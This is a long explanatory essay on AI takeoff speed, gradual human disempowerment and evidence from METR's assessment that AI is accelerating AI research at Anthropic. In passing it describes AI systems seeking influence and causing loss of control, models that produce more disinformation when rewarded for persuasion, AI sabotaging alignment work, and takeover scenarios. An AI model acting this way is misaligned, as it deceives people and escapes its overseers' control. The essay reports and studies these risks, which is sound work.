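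Each correction works for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for officials to understand, so they use another AI to supervise it, and they have to judge that AI by some other number. Christiano expected the same of companies, which would pursue profit by manipulating customers, and of legislation, which would increasingly be designed to seem helpful.

He called this "going out with a whimper". People would really be getting richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether the situation was any worse than ordinary lobbying or corruption. There might never be a moment when everyone recognised that things had gone wrong. (In the essay's second half, AI systems that seek influence for themselves turn this slow decline into a sudden loss of control.)

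Researchers have reproduced the problem on a small scale by training language models to win over simulated audiences. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Because the audiences were artificial, these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real election, but in both experiments dishonesty increased as a side effect of rewarding success.

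### Why no one can opt out alone

An institution that saw the danger could keep people in charge, but it would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. For example, if an AI trades better than people do, a fund whose managers approve every trade will usually lose to one that lets the AI act immediately. Christiano expected some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

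This pressure could start well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real AI use can disempower people, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they will win business from people working without AI. Important work could then drift away from what people value even while people are still involved in all of it.

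*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one kind of competitive pressure mathematically. Workers are also customers, so companies that replace them with AI reduce demand for their own industry's products. In the model, companies automate too much even though they can all foresee this effect.

With the paper's illustrative figures, replacing a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $30 saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wages elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in lost wages on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. A company with no competitors bears that whole loss. With ten equal companies, the one that automates the job loses only $3.50, and its rivals lose the rest.

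Each further job is also harder to automate. Suppose that the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last (an arbitrary choice). A company then automates until

70 − 35/N = 100a

where N is the number of companies and a is the share of jobs automated.

| Companies in the industry | Jobs automated | Profit gained per original job |
|---|---|---|
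| 1 | 35% | $6.10 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.60 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.20 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

When there are very many companies, their owners gain nothing from replacing 70% of workers. They would all do better if every company stopped at 35%, but a company that stopped there alone would give up savings and still face almost the whole fall in demand.

In the model, voluntary agreements fail because each company gains by breaking them. Universal basic income and taxes on capital income also fail, because they leave the incentive to automate unchanged. A tax on each automated job works, so a government could solve a problem that the companies can't solve themselves. The model doesn't cover governments racing one another, which have no higher authority to tax them.

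### What a longer takeoff adds

A longer takeoff gives all these pressures more time to take effect. In the imaginary country, a one-year takeoff would barely change the tax system, but a 15-year takeoff would leave workers with almost no financial leverage over the state. By year 10, AI firms provide 78% of government revenue, so a pause in AI development could bankrupt the government. Ten years without a catastrophe would also make warnings sound alarmist.

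People may also lose the ability to take the work back. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which institutions delegate to AI because people are less efficient, people's abilities then decline, and resistance becomes steadily harder. An AI that wanted to take over would also find it easier if it already ran most institutions.

More time also allows more groups to obtain powerful AI, and some may misuse it. The risk can grow quickly as the number of groups and years increases. As an invented example, if each group had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, five groups would create a risk of about 5% in one year, and fifty groups would create a risk of about 92% over five years. This calculation ignores the better defences that people would probably develop in five years.

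A shorter takeoff isn't necessarily safer overall. Christiano thought the problems his essay describes would be worse if progress were relatively fast, though he found them scary even with several years to respond. He expected much the same problems to occur inside an AI lab in a very fast takeoff, even though less AI would be in use around the world.

The outcome depends on whether institutions come to rely on AI faster than people can correct them. An extra five years helps if legislators use it to protect people's influence, but does harm if they just become more dependent on AI. A takeoff of only a few years, which Mowshowitz has in mind in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, might be especially bad. Companies can reorganise in that time, but many governments would struggle to rewrite their tax systems and constitutions.

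### Would owners and voters keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, argues in detail against this view. He says that if human labour loses its value, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest for them. Governments could also impose a tax of more than 50% on any income that AI systems earned. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, likewise predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

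Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that property and voting rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living. If everyone lived on investments or public payments, nobody would have that fallback, and people who lost their income might starve, as a pensioner who loses their pension may today. They add that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it.

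A critic answered that English kings did not lose their power through quiet, gradual change. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up powers knowing what had happened to those who refused. On that reading, the example looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by other countries' surrender. The critic has the stronger historical argument, but the pensioner's problem doesn't depend on that history.

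Owning capital would also protect only the people who have a lot of it. Davidson accepts that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but doubts that they would lose it too. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could be disempowered if honest AI told them what was coming. There are few of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. (The companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model choose only once.)

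One reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they are rich and powerful for a century before AI takes over. Leaders who refused would lose ground to those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A world ruled by a few dozen people doesn't count as doom by the usual definition, because humans still control it. But everyone else in the imaginary country would lose much the same influence.

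### Would people listen to honest AI?

AI could make people harder to disempower if everyone had an honest AI adviser that represented their interests. Voters could ask how a proposed law would affect them in ten years, and shareholders could ask what a company's AI was really doing. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that act for people as one possible protection.

People would still have to want honest advice. Davidson tried to construct the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete, along with hundreds of others that adapt AI for particular customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who insist on the truth use less AI and start fewer companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. The advice remains excellent on anything people can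 easily check, which makes its bias about the future hard to see.

Culture might change what people want. Davidson expects people to remain the main customers for whatever AI creates, and to copy those who are visibly doing well. Defenders of the argument reply that whoever produces most of the culture also shapes its customers' preferences. But groups that favour human control might need to pay for only 1% of AI-made content to make theirs as engaging as the rest, and people could then choose it because they liked its message.

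### Noticing and reversing a slow decline

Davidson argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. By contrast, people may discover an AI takeover or a coup too late to stop it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. In those scenarios, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, not necessarily peacefully, against changes that threaten them, which could stall or reverse the trend. Jedlička thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's reaction to the expected arrival of superintelligence, before the technology had its full effect.

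History suggests that people would resist, but resistance can only work while they can still withhold something the government needs. In the imaginary country, a month-long strike costs the government 7.5% of its revenue in year 0 and 0.2% in year 15. People would probably be angriest in the later years, when a strike would have almost no effect.

Early measurement would therefore be valuable. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose tracking which groups can settle a decision if all their members agree. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can win, which makes ten possible winning trios. If an AI system replaces one person, four all-human trios remain, and if AI replaces another, only one does. After a third replacement there are none, and the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining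 people, even though each step changed only one seat.

Counting seats on a committee doesn't fully measure AI's influence, because AI could also decide which options reach the committee. Five people might keep every vote but choose between two proposals that AI had picked from a hundred. Moon and Boudreaux include this kind of agenda control in their model. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people if it had to, which is close to the most important question.

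Figures on how widely people use AI are a poor measure of disempowerment. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who let AI write all their code may have gained power by doing so. Interviews might help distinguish them from programmers who no longer understand or control what they are building.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Christiano's essay describes what happens if people fail to solve alignment. In it, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.

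Kulveit and colleagues' version doesn't require AI that disobeys or seeks power. A finance ministry's AI could do exactly what the ministry asked and still help build a state that didn't need its citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers, also says the risk could remain even if developers prevented AI from seeking power, but notes disagreement about how serious it is. Mowshowitz calls it a "Phase 2" problem, which people would face only after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse.

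Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Defenders accept that the argument fails if aligned AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection. They mean something weaker, which is AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Davidson thinks even this weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

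Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. During the years of gradual decline, millions of superhuman AI systems would work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. They would probably either fix the remaining flaws or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be the more familiar danger of AI takeover. This is a good objection to any version of the argument that relies on flawed AI. It is much weaker against the finance ministry example, where the AI works as intended and alignment researchers would find nothing to fix.

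## The case that progress will be slow, late and manageable

Another group of writers expects AI to improve gradually but rejects both the early date for superintelligence and the high risk of catastrophe. In the argument that a gradual takeoff brings superintelligence sooner, AI takes over research work, this speeds up AI progress, and each gain brings the next one closer until AI becomes superintelligent. Few of these sceptics deny that AI will take over research work. They disagree about which later step fails, and so they expect different futures.

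### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its own AI development, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, replied that they were confusing six different things. To see how these differ, suppose a company wants to know whether removing near-duplicate pages from its training text would produce a better model.

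| Stage in Narayanan's chain | What it would mean at this company |
|---|---|
| Delegating a task | An engineer asks AI to write the filtering code, then checks it |
| Automating a task | AI writes and checks the code by itself |
| Automating a process | AI also chooses the question, runs the experiment and decides what to do with the result |
| Faster progress | The company's models improve more each year than they used to |
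| Recursive self-improvement | The better models then do this research better |
| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement arrives sooner than the one before |

A company can reach any of these stages without reaching the next. It might automate a thousand experiments and still progress no faster, because they all need the same chips or because most of them are about unimportant questions.

Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. In 2025, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all of a company's code, output would rise dramatically and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point but still need engineers. These teams release new versions somewhat faster, but Narayanan finds it unclear whether users are better off. The highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at zero.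 Narayanan doesn't expect a sudden change even if it reaches 100%.

Individual researchers can also work faster without their field progressing faster. Researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down, which Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox. AI could make this worse, since researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Narayanan thinks it is too early to know whether this will hurt the AI companies.

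Software is an imperfect precedent. A company that sells accounting software has to wait for its customers to want new features and learn to use them, whereas an AI company uses its own improved training code, so the delay between writing more code and benefiting from it should be shorter in AI research. But the precedent is still evidence against using the share of code written by AI to measure how much faster research is going.

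### People as the bottleneck

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for it. AI is compressing the middle layer, which was perhaps a third of the work.

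If AI made the middle layer, a third of a project's time, instantaneous and changed nothing else, projects would run 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two layers are arguably growing as the middle one shrinks. If they grew by a quarter, projects would run only 1.2 times as fast.

So Narayanan denies that automating tasks would make research much faster. In the earlier worked example, superintelligence took 10 years without AI's help and about 5.5 with it. If the work left to people limited research to 1.5 times the human speed, superintelligence would take about 7 years. A human bottleneck of that size would bring superintelligence later than supporters of the gradual path expect, but still sooner than if AI didn't help at all.

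Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck because it keeps people in control. They don't need to approve every task, as long as they can inspect the work and change its direction at enough points in the process, and companies invest in human understanding and in ways to control AI. Under those conditions, more capable AI doesn't have to be more dangerous.

The exception is fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Narayanan thinks people could lose control in that case, and would rather regulate this loop than limit computing power or wait for particular harms. OpenAI took a similar position in a post that Narayanan quotes, saying that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

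Narayanan's reassurance therefore depends on companies keeping human judgement in the research process. If that judgement is what slows research down, companies have a reason to remove it, because doing so would make them faster than their rivals. Narayanan takes seriously leading companies' claims that they are racing towards self-improvement. The argument doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck will last, but it gives governments a reason to protect it.

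### Adoption over decades

The wider framework comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They mean that AI will spread as electricity did, with a long delay between the technology becoming capable and people reorganising their work to use it.

Unreliability is one cause of the delay. Suppose an AI agent handles 70% of insurance claims correctly. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, the insurer can give it those and leave the rest to staff. If its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check every claim. Both agents would score 70% on the usual benchmarks. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models that three leading companies released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by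 only five or ten percentage points.

Companies also have to connect AI to their existing systems and supply it with knowledge that professionals have never written down. Legislators have to change rules that forbid some uses. Narayanan expects this to take a couple of decades, and points to jobs that were predicted to disappear but haven't. Geoffrey Hinton said about ten years ago that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, and there are now more of them. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable even though AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

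These arguments concern AI's effects, and a company could build superintelligence while hospitals were still adopting older models. Narayanan addresses that possibility separately, arguing that self-improvement, humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence are four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others. People commonly assume that the first leads to the second, and the second to the other two. "Self-improvement" might mean only that AI tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, as simpler programs have done for years. At the other extreme, it might mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help most where results are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity.

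The last obstacle to fast progress is outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of trials involving thousands of patients, and chaos makes a precise weather forecast a year ahead impossible, however clever the forecaster. Narayanan thinks many tasks have such limits, and that people are already close to a surprising number of them. On most other tasks, people are limited by their knowledge and tools rather than their biology, and AI is a tool they can use too.

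These limits are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would quickly cure cancer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over, because a takeover doesn't require clinical trials. Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by world output applies here too, because an AI could gain political or military power well before it had changed the economy much. An AI could also defeat people without being near the limits of what is possible, if it were sufficiently better than they are at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

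The creativity argument has also weakened quickly. In July 2026, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, though he called his explanations hypotheses. Four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This fits Narayanan's view that AI does best at verifiable work, since mathematicians can check a proof, but it suggests that verifiable work includes much of what people used to call creative.

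Narayanan thinks safety depends on refusing to hand certain roles to AI, and that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would itself be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same future. They expect competition to push institutions into it, whereas Narayanan thinks politics can prevent it with a lot of hard work.

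### A loop too weak to sustain itself

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts more of the "sooner" argument than Narayanan does. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he denies that each gain will bring the next one faster. On the best data he could find, the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

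Naam argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. In a follow-up that November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam added that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete were 33 times too high for work inside OpenAI.

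Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model by seven economists and two economists at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI (METR, 2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) very roughly estimates that acceleration would become self-sustaining at Anthropic if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A generous estimate of the gain from a step of that size is 9%, based on AI having made researchers four times as productive overall. The economists think even this is very likely too high, and say they have almost no direct evidence about the number that matters most.

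As a simplified example of what such a threshold means, suppose a company builds ten new models. The first takes six months, and each later one needs 15% more research than the one before. The company never adds staff or chips, so only AI can speed up its research.

| Research speed-up from each new model | Time spent on the tenth model | Time to build all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 10.2 years |
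| 2% | 18 months | 9.1 years |
| 9% | 10 months | 6.4 years |
| 15% | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 20% | 4 months | 4.2 years |

At 15%, AI's help exactly cancels the growing difficulty. Below that, each model takes longer than the last, and there is no explosion. But at 9% the ten models still arrive almost four years earlier than without AI's help. If Naam is measuring against the same threshold, his figure corresponds to a 1.5% to 3% speed-up, which saves about a year in this example. So his argument is strong against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't refute the "sooner" claim and only reduces the size of the effect.

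The answer also depends heavily on a quantity that people have barely measured. The generous estimate would need to be only 1.7 times higher to reach the threshold, and Naam's 5 to 10 times higher. He admits he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data. His remark that there was no sign of runaway acceleration also predates METR's November assessment, which found Anthropic's models improving at nearly twice their earlier rate.

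*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another obstacle, the time each round of the loop takes. In Christiano's example, each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the last, and the total stays under two years only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If building and testing a new model always takes at least a month, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each from then on, so growth never becomes infinite. Research speed would still increase about 4,000-fold in the first year of monthly doublings, so ruling out infinite growth is little comfort unless something else also slows the loop.

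Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a position close to Naam's. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says self-improvement is real but argues that it won't lead to a fast takeoff. He still expects at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies.

### Erdil's one in five

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Kokotajlo in November 2026. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

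Erdil traced the gap to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but better AI uses both more efficiently to make still better AI. The company might make ten years' progress in six months before this cycle dies out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. The scenario requires that cleverer use of the same chips and data can substitute for having more of them, which is in doubt. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot once they do.

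Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is later than Kokotajlo's forecast, but Erdil's timeline has been getting shorter. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, which sounds like a lower bar than full automation, if anything. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

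Patel had expected a debate but found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a lot. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one was high enough for the world to need a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

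Part of this disagreement is about how AI will behave. If an intelligence explosion carried an even chance of catastrophe, Erdil's 20% would imply a 10% risk of catastrophe before 2029, and Kokotajlo's 50% would imply 25%. Even a 10% risk would be an urgent problem. To think the danger is low, a sceptic therefore needs a view about how AI will behave as well as when it will arrive. The two discussed whether the friendliness of current AI is good evidence of how systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would behave.

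### Patel's replies to the sceptics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that discussion, had recently come to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, he thought it was probably most of a decade away. By mid-November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers some of the many objections to that essay.

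A reader who used AI at work every day said that nothing there looked like approaching superintelligence. Patel largely agreed, and said that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. It can solve a famous mathematics problem but can't replace Patel's video editor. But computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so AI could become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at other work. Patel imagines such AI making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would then produce systems that are good at other jobs too.

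This is a good answer to anyone who treats slow adoption as evidence of slow progress. An insurer's trouble with unreliable agents is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI can improve its training methods. But this answer doesn't refute Narayanan's prediction about the economy, because the economy could still change slowly until the improved systems arrived.

A second critic of Patel, Cindy Wu, argued that AI can improve a score once it has one, but that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a score that can't be gamed. Patel replied that researchers already have useful scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others might be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Methods that raise one score also tend to help with others. Researchers invented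 the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

Wu had also objected that good data takes costly human work. Patel cited a study, run with a Princeton student, of what improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the gain than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which took no expertise in any other field.

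The point about data is the more persuasive of the two because it describes work that AI could plausibly take over. But the more meaningful of the proposed scores take more computing power to measure. Testing an idea on the general relativity question, for example, means training a new model on old text each time. This again raises Erdil's doubt about how far a company can get with a fixed stock of chips. Somebody also still has to decide which scores are worth raising, and Narayanan expects people to keep that kind of work.

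### What scepticism can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their arguments establish less than they may seem to. Williams divides the view the sceptics oppose into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and scale. Sceptics of the kind Williams calls responsible accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can. They dispute only the speed and scale, expecting slower self-improvement, patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change.

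One general reason for this scepticism is that very few predictions of unprecedented change come true, so they need unusually good evidence. Williams finds none of the sceptics' arguments conclusive, however, and notes that their own forecasts have often been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025.

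Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, draws the opposite lesson from the record. The main dangers that people loudly warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't materialise on schedule. Lambert thinks anxious, competitive AI companies amplify any concern, and that the leap from recent incidents to human extinction "feels very religious". Williams and Lambert can both be right, because Williams is describing forecasts of what AI could do and Lambert is describing forecasts of the harm it would cause. An alarmist's good record of forecasting capabilities is not much evidence that their forecasts of harm will be accurate.

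A later date doesn't make superintelligence safe either. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that safety debates should centre on whether an explosion is near. Two months earlier, Noah Smith wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. If Erdil's median is right, governments have about fourteen years, enough time to pass laws and test them, but the dependence on AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also become hard to reverse in that time.

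## Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The argument that a gradual takeoff brings superintelligence sooner depends on AI speeding up AI research well before superintelligence exists. Until late 2026, the public evidence on whether it does came mainly from AI companies' surveys of their own staff. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the evaluation group METR.

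### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

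METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising Anthropic's redactions.

Most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were judging performance on well-specified tasks, and said the link to broader real-world ability was uncertain.

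The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic includes models it hasn't released.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
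| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. Anthropic's models gained roughly two years' worth of points in one year.

The 1.4 figure matters because it is the only one in the table that covers more than one company. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. It also suggested that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real ability. The public data don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The best models already answer most questions correctly, so a few hard questions heavily influence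 the score.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

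Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, such as estimates of progress in algorithms. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the full version might not settle the question either.

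In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR, its evaluator, calculated a similar figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. This is only a partial check on Anthropic's estimate, because METR relied on Anthropic's data.

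In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From twice as fast to a multiplier of 1.7

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, used METR's figures to estimate how many times faster AI progress runs because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this pace multiplier at 1.7.

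If AI and other factors multiply together to double the speed, and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The other factors contribute about 1.15. Adding 80% of the extra speed to the original speed instead gives 1.8. The choice of method makes little difference compared with the uncertainty in METR's figures. On the logarithmic method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI multiplier between 1.2 and 2.4. The figure of 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3, if AI's share is the same for them.

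The 1.7 figure is today's pace relative to the pace before October 2025, when AI was already giving researchers some help. The multiplier relative to having no AI would be slightly higher.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

A multiplier of 1.7 is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because AI progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. A researcher with twice as many ideas but the same number of chips has to either test only the most promising half or test all of them on smaller models.

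Suppose that software research provides 55% of AI progress, as Greenblatt estimated in 2025, and extra training compute provides the rest at a constant rate. Suppose also that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software research. If L is researchers' productivity and E is the computing power available for experiments, both compared with their normal levels, then

Pace of software research = √(L × E)

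Pace of AI progress = 0.45 + 0.55 × √(L × E)

The table keeps E at 1, so AI makes researchers more productive but they have no more computing power than usual.

| Researchers' productivity | Pace of software research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 5.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
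| 8 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up AI progress by only about 17%. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI has to make researchers about five times as productive.

Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, software research must be perhaps two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because a faster company runs out of easy ideas sooner and then needs more labour for each new improvement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier estimated that about five times the labour would double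 progress.

A sceptic can use the same arithmetic against METR. A fivefold gain in productivity is extraordinary, and anyone who finds it unbelievable has a reason to think AI accounts for less than 80% of the acceleration. But if METR is roughly right, experiments can't limit research as much as some sceptics suggest. The earlier illustration of Amdahl's law capped research at 1.7 times normal speed, but on the table's assumptions, a pace multiplier of 1.7 requires software research to run 2.3 times as fast.

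### What Anthropic's employees report

Anthropic's employees do report gains of about this size. Cotra cites informal reports that the company's internal models now give them about a twelvefold gain. In March 2026, 130 employees answered a survey about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it had quadrupled their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower.

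One difficulty is knowing what employees mean by "four times". Redwood Research suggests making the question precise by asking whether the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee instead did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things isn't four times as productive by this measure.

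METR (2026) had already criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in a February risk report, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. METR agreed with the report that the risk from the model was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

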